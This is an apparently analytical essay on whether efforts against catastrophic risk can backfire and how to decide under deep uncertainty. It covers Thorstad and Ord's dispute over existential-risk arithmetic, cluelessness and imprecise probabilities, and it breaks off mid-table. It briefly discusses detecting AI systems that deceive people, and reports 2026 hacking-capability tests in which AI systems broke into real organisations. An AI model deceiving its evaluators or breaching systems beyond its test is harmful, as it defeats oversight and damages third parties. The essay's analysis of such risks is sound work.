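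If we thought the four values of k in the table equally likely beforehand, the probability that most scenarios are helpful would be about 60%. Lewis favours combining our impressions in this way, while DiGiovanni would regard the equal weights as arbitrary. But a funder could investigate k by asking opponents of a plan to write some of the scenarios, or by checking how many of the drawbacks of earlier projects their planners had foreseen. The results still wouldn't settle whether to go ahead, because one very bad scenario can outweigh four mildly good ones.

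### Possible backfires in work on AI

Some of the best-known efforts that may have backfired were meant to make AI safe. In the early 2000s, a few writers began warning that AI might one day threaten humanity. They hoped to make people more careful, but some readers reacted by building AI. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to give these warnings, with helping the AI company DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

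This is good evidence that the warnings helped to start AI companies, but not that the warnings increased the risk. To conclude that, we would need to know whether others would soon have started similar companies anyway, and whether they would have taken less care. The warnings also encouraged research into safeguards. DiGiovanni says only that the warnings might have backfired, though he thinks the harm could easily have outweighed the benefit if making AI safe is harder than making it powerful.

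*Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about backfire, includes the computer scientist Wei Dai's argument that solving an AI system's obvious safety problems leaves less time to solve its hidden ones. Company leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see that it has an unsolved safety problem, but they may release one with a problem that is hard to understand. Solving the obvious problems therefore brings the release forward. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each year of solving a hidden problem. If an obvious problem delays the release for ten years, they have a 40% chance of solving the hidden one in time. If extra work on the obvious problem shortens the delay to eight years, the chance falls to 34%.

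Dai's argument depends on the leaders waiting until the obvious problem is solved. If competition would make them release the system after eight years anyway, the extra work would remove a danger without bringing the release forward. And if he is right, his argument supports working on hidden problems or making them easier to see, which is still safety work.

In an October 2025 interview, Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large grants for reducing risks from AI, gave other examples. Research into detecting AI systems that deceive people could lead developers to choose a method that fails over one that would have worked, or could give them a false sense of security. Suppose a company has 100 systems, ten of them dangerous, and cautiously releases 30 picked at random, including about three dangerous ones. Researchers then invent a test that catches six of the ten. If the company trusts the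 test and releases all 94 systems that pass, four of them will be dangerous. The test would have to catch more than seven to bring that number below three.

Karnofsky gives examples of how safety work could do harm, but no evidence of how often it does. We can tell stories like this about almost anything. He does, however, give a reason to expect more backfires in AI than in, say, global health. Most actions that affect AI policy either concentrate power or spread it out, and both have dangers. Whatever someone is trying to do, some coalition is trying to do the opposite.

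Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, discussed a similar conflict in an interview the following month. If only a few companies build advanced AI, they are easier to coordinate and regulate. But then a few people hold a great deal of power, which has usually turned out badly. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, noted that well-informed people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose that keeping the number of companies small would cut this risk by a tenth but add one percentage point to the risk of a disastrous seizure of power. If the chance of losing control is 1 in 2, the policy lowers the total risk by about 4 percentage points. If it is 1 in 1,000, the policy raises the total risk by almost one point. Here both effects are easy to foresee, but people disagree about their size.

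A pause in AI development is harder to judge because so many of its effects are uncertain. DiGiovanni describes someone weighing these effects. A pause would give safety researchers and governments more time. But researchers might learn little from systems unlike the dangerous ones that come later, careful companies might obey the pause while reckless ones caught up, and computing power would accumulate during the pause. If forced to guess, this person would say that a pause lowers the risk, but they feel that the guess is arbitrary. DiGiovanni offers this as an illustration and isn't confident that we have to suspend judgement about a pause.

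In 2026, AI systems being tested for hacking ability broke into the computers of real organisations. Companies run such tests to find out how dangerous a system is before they release it, so in these cases a safety measure directly caused some of the harm it was meant to prevent. That harm is well documented, but the tests may still have made a global catastrophe less likely, by revealing what the systems could do while the damage was still small. They could well have been better than releasing the systems untested, though they were worse than running the same tests on properly isolated computers.

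### Drawing attention to a danger

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the usual ways of studying existential risk may increase harm. People who believe that humanity's survival is at stake may accept exceptional measures, such as mass surveillance, which governments can then misuse. Governments have abused emergency powers for other reasons, but this doesn't show that research on existential risk has led them to do so, or that the danger of such abuse outweighs what the research has achieved. Cremer and Kemp want to reform the field, partly by making its policy recommendations more democratic, rather than close it down.

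There is better evidence that warnings about a weapon can make people interested in acquiring it. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his colleagues had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then started a small biological weapons programme, though as far as anyone knows it never produced a usable weapon. It is unclear whether the warnings increased the total risk, since they also led governments to prepare for attacks.

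### A small catastrophe as a lesson

In 2024 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggested that preventing a nuclear war might make extinction more likely. A war fought with today's weapons would probably leave survivors, and the experience might motivate them to prevent a later war with much more destructive weapons. He presents this as a reason to doubt our judgements about the distant future, and doesn't want anyone to start a war.

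The historical evidence on such lessons is mixed. The First World War didn't prevent the Second. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and agreed to limit nuclear tests, so people can also learn from a near miss. A nuclear war might also leave survivors poorer, angrier and less able to deal with the next danger.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how deadly the catastrophe would be, as Jim Buhler shows in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), a short story for the same week of essays. The passengers want to get off the train before it reaches a country where beliefs about what does good are no better justified than their opposites. The decision gets less clear at each station. At the first, it is easy to refuse to press a button that is certain to make humanity vanish. At the next stations, the passengers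 decide whether to stop a superintelligent AI that wants to kill everyone, then a group of brilliant bioengineers with the same aim, then the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. Later decisions are whether to stop an American first strike on Russia and, eventually, whether to lobby the American government to take the existential risk from nuclear weapons more seriously.

An invented example shows why confidence falls. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction from later dangers if we stop an attack. If we don't stop it and some people survive, the later risk could fall to 18% because of what they learned, or rise to 22% because of the damage. The table shows how much stopping the attack lowers the total risk of extinction.

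| Chance that the attack kills everyone | If survivors learn from it | If survivors are weakened by it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 71.8 points | 72.2 points |
| 30% | 22.6 points | 25.4 points |
| 10% | 6.2 points | 9.8 points |
| 1% | −1.2 points | 2.8 points |

Whether survivors learn hardly matters in the upper rows, but it determines the sign in the bottom row, which is probably closest to a nuclear war as people usually imagine one. Stopping such a war would still save an enormous number of lives, which is reason enough to do it, but we can't be as sure that it would make extinction less likely.

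Lobbying adds more steps between the effort and its effect on risk. If a campaign has a 1 in 100 chance of changing government policy, its expected benefit is a hundredth of what the change would achieve. That alone doesn't affect whether the campaign does more good than harm in expectation, because any expected harm from the new policy shrinks by the same factor. But some side effects can occur even if the campaign fails. Buhler mentions that work on nuclear risk may draw attention away from AI. If the campaign succeeds, rivals may see the new American policy as hostile, or the government may become more worried about Russia and readier to retaliate.

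A commenter on the story objects that the extinction button is an easy case only because its description includes the outcome. If the button just had a label saying it causes extinction, we would have to ask whether to believe the label. Buhler replies that the superintelligent AI might fail, yet stopping it still seems clearly right. So we don't need certainty, but his reply doesn't give us a real decision that passes the test, and he doesn't claim to have found one.

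Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition for that week drew 76 essays and that Buhler's made the shortlist. None of the essays significantly changed the three judges' minds. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so this is only weak evidence that his argument is right.

The train example also suggests that a lobbyist should check records of earlier campaigns for the harms on Buhler's list, since some of them leave traces. The records might show whether rival governments treated a larger American non-proliferation budget as a threat, or whether officials who became more worried about nuclear weapons supported talks or new missiles. A lobbyist who finds that these officials usually supported talks still can't measure a campaign's effect on the risk of extinction, but has a better reason to expect a good effect than the campaign's aim.

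## How far lowering one risk raises the chance of long-run survival

Suppose a lobbyist's campaign lowers the risk that a particular danger kills everyone this century. Humanity still has to survive this century's other dangers and those of every later century. The chance of a long future therefore rises by less than the risk falls, sometimes by much less.

Write d for the amount by which an action lowers the risk of extinction this century, and S for the chance that humanity goes on to have a long future if it survives this century. Then

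gain in the chance of a long future = d × S

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, and that a long future means surviving ten centuries. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.8^10, or 10.7%. An action that cuts this century's risk to 18% raises the chance of surviving this century by 2 percentage points. The chance of surviving the other nine is 0.8^9, or 13.4%, so the chance of a long future rises by 2 × 0.134, or about 0.27 percentage points. The gain is larger if the action also lowers the risk in later centuries.

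| Centuries in which the risk is 18% instead of 20% | Chance of surviving ten centuries |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10.7% |
| The first | 11.0% |
| The first three | 11.6% |
| All ten | 13.7% |

Cutting the risk in all ten centuries raises the chance of long-run survival by about eleven times as much as cutting it in one. But someone alive today has much less influence over the risk in the year 2900 than over the risk now.

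### One century's risk and the total risk

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a scenario he considered conservative, in which Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years. That makes 10^16 future lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, since 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8.

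The multiplication is correct, but Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, considers it misleading because the cut has to be in the total risk over ten million centuries, not in the risk this century. If the risk is the same in every century, it must be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long. Many people who work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about a hundred thousand times higher.

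Bostrom's conclusion requires d × S to be 10^−8. If surviving this century guaranteed survival for the whole billion years, d would only need to be 10^−8. But if S is one in a million, this century's risk has to fall by one percentage point, a million times as much.

Toby Ord replied to Thorstad in an online discussion of the paper, also titled *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He says that Bostrom needs only a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that the risk will one day become extremely low, and that the action itself doesn't have to make it so low. The nautilus, a relative of the squid, has survived for about 500 million years, so such low risks do occur in nature. Ord's own estimate of the chance is much higher than one in a million. He is right that an action needn't make all later centuries safe to be valuable. But what it achieves still depends on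 S, and if the chance is only one in a million, lowering only this century's risk by 10^−8 wouldn't save most of Bostrom's 100 million lives.

### The risks that an action leaves in place

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the cost of saving a year of life by making extinction from disease less likely. They reckoned that bringing the world's health systems up to international standards for a century would cost about $250 billion, and assumed that this would prevent 1% of the biological catastrophes that could end humanity. They also assumed that about ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for roughly a million years, which puts 10^16 years of life at stake. So

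cost per year of life = $250 billion / (N × 10^16 × 0.01)

where N is the number of such catastrophes to expect in a century. They estimated N in three ways: from a survey at a 2008 conference, from the chance of accidents and misuse in research on dangerous viruses, and from how often wars and terrorist attacks kill very large numbers of people.

The figure of 10^16 is reasonable only if humanity can expect to survive the whole million years after escaping a plague. Thorstad objects that it leaves out background risk, the existential risk that an action doesn't affect. If the total risk is 20% a century, preventing extinction this century gains an average of only five centuries, including this one, instead of 10,000, so the benefit is 2,000 times smaller. If the same spending somehow cut biological risk by 1% in every century, the benefit would still be about 400 times smaller than the original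 estimate. The table applies his formulas to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of N.

| Source of N | Original cost per year of life | With 20% total risk, if the cut lasts for ever | With 20% total risk, if the cut lasts one century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Virus research | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million |
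| Wars and attacks | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad's own costs for the survey go no higher than $200 and $1,000, because he takes its lower estimate of N to be 0.5% instead of 0.05%. The right-hand column is the fairest comparison, since the $250 billion pays for one century of protection. Every figure in it is above the roughly $100 per year of life that he takes as typical of the best global health charities. Even if the total risk were only 1% a century, cutting the risk for one century would cost $1,800 to $5,000 per year of life, using the estimate based on wars and attacks.

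Another of Thorstad's objections, which Ord found more interesting, is that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the number of catastrophes and the length of the future separately, although a world with more catastrophes probably has a shorter future. Suppose we are equally likely to be in a safe world, with an N of 0.1% and 10^16 years of life ahead, or a dangerous one, with an N of 3% and 10^14 years ahead. Multiplying the average N by the average number of years gives an expected loss about 12 times the correct figure.

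On background risk, Ord replies that it isn't unreasonable to expect humanity to last as long as a typical species. Uncertainty also raises the average, since even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would add 1.25 million years to humanity's expected future, more than the whole period in the model. If the risk does stay high, he thinks the benefit of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to "large". Millett and Snyder-Beattie's results partly support this. When they discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so that distant generations hardly counted, the survey estimate gave a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per year of life, which rich countries often pay for health care. But the other two estimates gave at least $190,000.

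### How many people a long future would contain

William MacAskill imagined future people as stick figures, each standing for ten billion lives. If the Earth's population stays at ten billion for another 500 million years, there will be five million stick figures. Thorstad thinks this confuses how many people the Earth could support with how many there will be. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, and in most rich countries they have had fewer than two for decades. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, which is two or three stick figures instead of five million.

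Population size mostly affects how valuable a long future would be, but a population that keeps shrinking will eventually die out even without a catastrophe. At 1.66 children per woman and 30 years per generation, today's eight billion people would have fewer than a million living descendants in about 1,500 years.

Groups that have many children might come to make up most of the population and reverse the decline. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and that children don't reliably want families as large as their parents'. But nobody can know what people will want in a thousand years. Ord thinks the number of people a place can support predicts its long-run population only roughly, but better than extending present trends for millions of years. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) adds that even a 1%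 chance that people will fill the available space makes the expected population at least 1% of the original estimate. That reduces MacAskill's number by at most a factor of 100, instead of about two million.

Thorstad also corrects a much more optimistic model by Christian Tarsney, in which people start settling other stars within a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. On Tarsney's figures, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad supposes instead that settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to the next star, five light years away. For preventing extinction to do more good, the later risk then has to be below about 0.15% a century.

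### Why high risk can lower the value of reducing it

People usually assume that the higher the risk of extinction, the more important it is to reduce it. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) argues that the opposite is often true. He starts with a simple model developed by Ord, in which every century is worth v and has the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

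v × (1 − r) / r

With a risk of 20%, the future is worth four centuries, and with a risk of 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that an action reduces this century's risk by a fraction f. It lowers the probability of extinction by f × r, and on average each extinction prevented gains 1/r centuries. Multiplying these gives

value of the action = f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because the starting level of risk cancels out. Cutting this century's risk to zero is worth only one century. Lowering the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the starting risk is higher. One point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%.

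If later centuries are more valuable than this one, perhaps because more people will live in them, high risk makes an even bigger difference. Suppose value grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century from now is 100 times as valuable as this one. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth half of this century's value if r is 20%, but 50 times this century's value if r is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 times this century's value at the higher risk and about 50,000 times at the lower. Growth puts most of the value far in the future, and a dangerous world probably won't last that long.

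A permanent cut changes this less than one might expect. Titotal, in a comment on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, considers an invention that permanently halves a 20% risk, which lengthens the expected future from four centuries to nine.

Ord says he had already made the same general point in *The Precipice*. Prevention this century is less valuable when the risk in later centuries is high. A high risk this century doesn't by itself make it less valuable, but the simple model can't show this because it gives every century the same risk. If this century's risk is 20% but every later century's is 2%, halving this century's risk is worth five centuries, compared with half a century if every century's risk is 20%.

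### If the danger passes

Many people who think the risk is high expect it to fall. Carl Sagan thought a civilisation passes through a dangerous period after it invents technologies that can destroy it, and becomes safe if it learns to control them. Following Sagan, Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. He agrees that the hypothesis could make preventing extinction enormously valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

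The table shows how much the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries rises if this century's risk falls from 20% to 18%. The risk stays at 20% per century for the rest of the dangerous period.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 centuries | 0.00007 points | 0.59 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 centuries | 0.00001 points | 0.10 points | 0.24 points |
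| 50 centuries | almost 0 | 0.00001 points | 0.00003 points |

Thorstad compares this with a person's own survival. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, should do a great deal to survive the weekend. If the same daily risk lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do about today's risk, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

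Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall that much. One is that humanity will become wiser and more united. But a country with 5% of the world's people that began acting for everyone would protect only 20 times as many people, while the risk has to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. In what Thorstad considers one of the best arguments, Leopold Aschenbrenner says that people can be expected to spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new technology rather than from consumption, that safety technology such as asteroid deflection can be dangerous too, and that countries tend to leave protecting the world to each other.

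Settling other planets would protect humanity from some disasters, such as an asteroid impact. But according to Harris, Thorstad thinks it would help little against bioterrorism or AI systems that don't share human aims.

*High risk, low reward* leaves out the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, which a commenter on Harris's summary considers the main reason people expect it to end. In the same discussion, Wei Dai argues that once people have developed nearly every possible technology, new inventions will no longer surprise them and they can build defences against every known danger. He thinks there is perhaps a 20% chance that some danger has no affordable defence. Titotal considers it wishful thinking to expect AI to keep every risk close to zero for ever. Even if Dai is right, later generations would have to keep paying for the defences. If this generation runs a 1 in 10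 risk, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average risk per generation down to one in a million.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that the time of perils hypothesis needs only a reasonable chance of being true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after escaping today's danger. Then S is 1%, and preventing extinction is worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were certain. That is still an enormous value if the future could contain 10^52 people.

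This is a strong reply about expected value, but the objection is still mostly right about probability. If S is 1%, cutting this century's risk by two percentage points raises the chance of a long future by only 0.02 points. Ord acknowledges that much of the value in such estimates comes from a small chance of an extremely long future, and that people might reasonably be wary of comparing actions this way. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay adds that the argument now depends on a technology powerful enough to remove all the other risks, and that extra assumptions like this make it much less attractive to many people, including funders.

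### Where the saved probability goes

S is also in doubt because, if humanity would otherwise die out in 2030, the easiest thing to achieve may be to delay extinction until 2031. An action can then make extinction in 2030 much less likely while hardly changing the chance of a future lasting millions of years. Someone who holds this view can point out that the measurable benefits of health programmes seem to fade within decades or centuries, and can expect the effects of preventing extinction to fade too.

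One answer is that the chance of reaching the distant future is the chance of surviving this year, multiplied by the chance of surviving next year, and so on. Raising this year's chance raises the product unless some of the later chances fall, and it isn't clear why preventing extinction now would make people worse at preventing it later. A brief intervention can also have a lasting effect. A midwife who saves a baby during a difficult birth usually adds decades to its life.

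These answers seem right about dangers that could strike any world. But the worlds that come closest to extinction may be unusually bad at avoiding it, in which case S should not be the average chance of a long future. Suppose we think our world is equally likely to be careful, with a 1% risk of extinction every century, or reckless, with a 39% risk. The average risk this century is 20%. Our chance of surviving ten centuries is about 46%, compared with 10.7% if the risk were known to be 20% every century, because a careful world would very probably survive. If humanity survives this century, its chance of surviving the next nine is 57%.

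Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth in both kinds of world. The average cut is two points, and multiplying that by 57% gives an estimated gain of 1.1 points in the chance of surviving ten centuries. The actual gain is about 0.07 points, because nearly all the extinctions the action prevents would happen in the reckless world, which has only about a 1% chance of surviving the following nine centuries.

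For an asteroid, 57% would be close to the right figure, because a world's recklessness doesn't affect its chance of being hit. For a nuclear war that could kill everyone, the figure is probably lower, since a world on the brink of such a war is more likely to be reckless. A ceasefire that leaves the same leaders with the same weapons may only postpone the war. An agreement that also removes most of the weapons, or makes another crisis less likely, raises the chance of long-run survival more, even if both lower this year's risk by the same amount.

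## Choosing when the direction of an effect is in doubt

A donor may think hard about how a project could backfire and still be unable to say whether it would make a catastrophe more or less likely. They have to decide what to do with the money anyway, and what they should do depends partly on whether their evidence supports a single probability that the project helps or only a range of probabilities.

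### A slight lean towards helping

Suppose a project will either save 8,000 lives in expectation or cost 8,000, and nobody is sure which. Let p be the probability that it helps, g the good it does if it helps, and h the harm it does if it backfires. Then

expected value = p × g − (1 − p) × h

This is a precise expected value, because p, g and h are single numbers. When g and h are equal, it is positive whenever p is above 50%. At 50.1%, the project saves 16 lives in expectation. A donor who goes by expected value and has no other use for the money should therefore fund it, even though it is almost as likely to do harm as good.

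| Probability that the project helps | Lives saved, if a backfire is as bad as success is good | Lives saved, if a backfire is a tenth worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50.1% | 16 | −383 |
| 51% | 160 | −232 |
| 55% | 800 | 440 |
| 60% | 1,600 | 1,280 |

Suppose a project costs $1 million and would save 8,000 lives if it worked or cause 8,000 deaths if it backfired, while a health charity could save 200 lives with the same money. The project is the better choice in expectation only if its chance of working is above 51.25%. If a backfire would do a tenth more harm than success would do good, that chance has to be above 52.4% for the project to do any net good in expectation, even if the money has no other use. So a donor who knows only that a project is more likely to help than to harm doesn't know whether to fund it.

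On this approach, today's choice is the same whether the 51% comes from a long record or a hunch. Some philosophers think that no single number is right when the evidence is very thin.

### When the evidence supports only a range

Suppose a campaign will either lower some risk by 5 units or raise it by 5 units. The evidence puts the probability of lowering it, p, between 30% and 80%, but gives no reason to pick one number in that range. The campaign therefore has an imprecise expected value, 10p − 5, which ranges from −2 to +3.

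Taking the middle of the range gives different results depending on whether we average probabilities or odds. The average of 30% and 80% is 55%, which gives an expected value of +0.5. Averaging the equivalent odds, 3 to 7 and 4 to 1, gives a probability of about 69% and an expected value of +1.9. Defenders of imprecise values think that choosing between these averages would be arbitrary.

Under maximality, a common rule for such cases, a person may choose any action unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range. Doing nothing has a value of 0, which is better than funding the campaign if the probability is 30% and worse if it is 80%, so the donor may do either. A more cautious donor who compared the two actions only by their worst values would do nothing.

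Judging the campaign neither better nor worse than doing nothing is different from being indifferent between the two. Someone who is indifferent between two £10 notes will prefer either one if it comes with an extra penny. But suppose the campaign's organisers add a small side project that is certain to lower the risk by 0.1 units. The range becomes −1.9 to +3.1, which still includes zero, so the campaign is still neither better nor worse than doing nothing. A small drawback doesn't settle the matter either. The side project would have to lower the risk by more than 2 units to make the campaign better than doing nothing at every probability, and a drawback would have to be as bad as raising the risk by more than 3 units to make it worse at every probability.

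One option can be clearly better than another even when their ranges overlap. The campaign with the side project is better than the same campaign without it at every probability, although their ranges are almost identical. So donors who can't tell whether a kind of work helps can still compare some versions of it.

### From Lenman's bandit to complex cluelessness

In 2000 James Lenman illustrated his doubts about judging actions by their consequences with the example of a bandit who raids a village in what is now Germany around 100 BC. On a whim, the bandit spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Nearly everything we do affects who meets whom and when children are conceived, so ordinary actions may have effects this large that we can't foresee.

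The usual answer is that such effects cancel out in expectation. The woman's descendants were just as likely to prevent a great crime as to commit one. The bandit could therefore ignore both possibilities and act on what he could foresee, which was that she would live.

Hilary Greaves accepted something like this answer in *Cluelessness* (2016), but only for what she called simple cluelessness, in which we have no more reason to expect a given distant effect from one action than from the other. She thought complex cluelessness was a more serious problem. It arises when we have some reasons to think one action's further effects will tend to be better, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. For example, giving people mosquito nets saves children's lives, which may change the size of the population for generations. A larger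 population might produce more discoveries or put more strain on the environment. These effects are not random, so we can't assume they cancel out.

The distant effects would also have to cancel out almost exactly. Suppose an action has a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit and distant effects of either +1,000 or −1,000. If the probability that the distant effects are good is 50%, the action is worth 1 unit. If it is 49.9%, the action is worth −1. The sign changes at 49.95%, and few people would claim to know the balance of distant effects that accurately.

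Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* combines this problem with the maximality rule. He argues that, because indirect effects matter so much and are so hard to judge, many priorities that effective altruists have proposed conflict with apparently reasonable assumptions about how to act under deep uncertainty.

DiGiovanni gives another reason to doubt that unknown effects cancel. When people discover a consequence they had not thought of, it should change what they expect of the consequences they still haven't thought of, and there is no reason for those expectations to balance exactly. A commenter replied that this is good news, since anyone who knows which way their estimates are biased can correct them. DiGiovanni answered that our information points in several directions and we can't tell what the overall correction should be. That answer will satisfy only people who already accept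 imprecise values, because those who believe in precise ones will say that an unclear correction averages out to some number, probably a small one.

### DiGiovanni's three premises

DiGiovanni's 2026 summary states the case most generally. It concerns preferences based on an impartial comparison of consequences, one that counts everyone affected equally, wherever and whenever they live.

1. The normative premise: to justify such a preference for A over B, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
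2. The conceptual premise: if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no grounds for expecting that A's value would be higher than B's, lower, or the same.
3. The empirical premise: for any two actions, our understanding is that coarse.

So nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other because of its total consequences. But DiGiovanni thinks people can still have reason to be honest or compassionate, for instance, and can decide what to do based on those reasons.

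Giving up on consequences altogether would be hard, however. In the comments on *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred 2026), the post that opened the competition for critiques of this argument, Tremlett passes on a judge's remark that almost any plausible moral view implies that we should save two drowning children rather than one, other things being equal. The judge says we need to explain how we can compare consequences in that case without bringing back the doubts about all the others.

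### Do we need a comparison of all the consequences?

There are several objections to the normative premise. Nate Soares and others rightly point out that we always have to choose something, even if only to do nothing. But having to choose doesn't in itself give us a reason to favor a particular option, just as having to pick one of two sealed envelopes doesn't give someone a reason to pick the left one.

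David Thorstad and Mogensen suggest that we can use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to compare actions without estimating each action's total value. DiGiovanni replies that a heuristic gives us an impartial reason only if we have grounds for thinking that it favours actions with better consequences. This objection seems right for a rule such as "support arms control", since nobody has a record of how well following it prevents extinction.

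Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman defend precise estimates by arguing that people who use them make better decisions. DiGiovanni thinks this begs the question, because someone has to say what "better" means. If they mean better on average over past decisions, they are assuming that the next decision resembles the past ones. Arepo, a commenter on Tremlett and Aldred's post, answers that precise estimates work well in the short term and that short-term and long-term decisions don't differ in principle. But forecasters get feedback only on their short-term estimates.

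Richard Chappell and Mogensen each object that some actions plainly have better consequences than others, so any argument that implies otherwise must have a false premise. DiGiovanni replies that we can't simply see which action has the better total consequences, because the total consists of many effects that we have to weigh. When people find it obvious that preventing a nuclear war is better than letting it happen, they are probably thinking of the people the war would kill, and they are right that preventing it is better for those people.

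The objection still has some force against a chain of uncertain premises. Someone who gives each of DiGiovanni's three premises an independent probability of 80% should give only about 51% to all of them being true. DiGiovanni also rejects the argument that, because nothing is lost if comparisons are impossible, this person should wager on the other 49% and act as if they were possible. On his view, the chance that comparisons are possible is like the side project worth 0.1 units, a small extra reason that may not settle an unclear comparison.

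### Paying for incomparability

Other critics argue that treating options as incomparable leads people into bad choices. Johan Gustafsson (2022) uses what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose a donor holds a small project that is certain to lower the risk by 0.1 units. The donor may trade it for the campaign with the range from −2 to +3, since neither is better. The donor may then trade the campaign for nothing, since again neither is better. A donor who makes both trades has given up a sure benefit of 0.1 units for nothing.

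Adam Elga gives a similar argument for precise probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Suppose one bet loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and a second bet wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. If the probability of the claim is anywhere from 30% to 80%, the first bet has an expected value between −$5 and $7.50, and the second between −$2.50 and $10. A person who considers the bets separately may refuse both, although together they pay $5 whether or not the claim is true.

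DiGiovanni replies that the money pump works only if what is reasonable now depends only on the choices still ahead, which he finds less plausible than his normative premise. A donor who remembers giving up the small project can refuse the last exchange. This reply seems adequate, since maximality doesn't require anyone to accept either exchange. But both examples are a good reason to judge choices together. Two grants that each look doubtful may be clearly worthwhile as a pair if one helps exactly when the other does harm.

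Caspar Hare (2010) raised a harder puzzle. Suppose two boxes each hold a cheque for a different cause, and a coin toss decided which cheque went in which box. The causes are incomparable, and an extra dollar for either wouldn't change that. Someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. Taking that box seems obviously right, because each box is equally likely to hold either cheque and only one has the dollar. Yet the person choosing knows that if they looked inside, they would find no reason to prefer the left-hand box, whichever cheque it held. So they must either give up the dollar or go against the view they know they would hold if they were better informed.

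DiGiovanni cites Hare, along with Tarsney and colleagues (2025), for the objection that incomparability violates plausible principles about deferring to a better-informed self. He answers that these principles don't show which option has the better expected consequences, so they can't justify preferring either. He is right, but if the principles are true, the options may be comparable even though we can't tell how they compare. That would be a problem for his argument, but it wouldn't help a donor choose.

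### Is ignorance of this kind special?

Greaves and MacAskill think that consequences we haven't conceived of are no more of a problem for precise values than ordinary uncertainty is, because in both cases we lack information and have to make trade-offs anyway. DiGiovanni sees a difference. Someone who bets on a die can list the six outcomes before assigning probabilities to them, but nobody can list a treaty's outcomes over a million years in any detail.

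In *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), Ben West compares his estimates to the running results of an unfinished calculation. When he learned of a consideration about animals that changed his mind, he already had all the relevant facts and had only failed to put them together. The comparison makes discovering a new consideration seem less mysterious, and perhaps more like changing one's mind after further thought. It doesn't by itself show how far the present result is from the final one, or whether the final one will be positive or negative.

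DiGiovanni points out that what donors should do if they reject his argument depends on why they reject it. Donors who think we may ignore the consequences we are clueless about should arguably concentrate on problems of the near future. Those who think we can always make a best guess about all the consequences should take strange and remote possibilities into account, however uncomfortable that is.

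### Getting more out of a range

Tremlett and Aldred announced an extra prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution. They report that the judges didn't award it, though it remains open. The two best-placed critics of maximality tried to show that a donor can learn more from a range of values than it seems.

An essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley won the $2,500 first prize. His argument is about actions that aren't the best available at any probability in the range. Suppose a rival government will respond either to firmness or to concessions, and the probability that it responds to firmness could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

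| Grant | Reduction in risk if the rival responds to firmness | If it responds to concessions | Expected reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For a firm policy | 10 | 0 | 3 to 8 |
| For a conciliatory policy | 0 | 10 | 2 to 7 |
| For a small project that works either way | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| For a policy chosen by tossing a coin | 10 or 0, equally likely | 10 or 0, equally likely | 5 |

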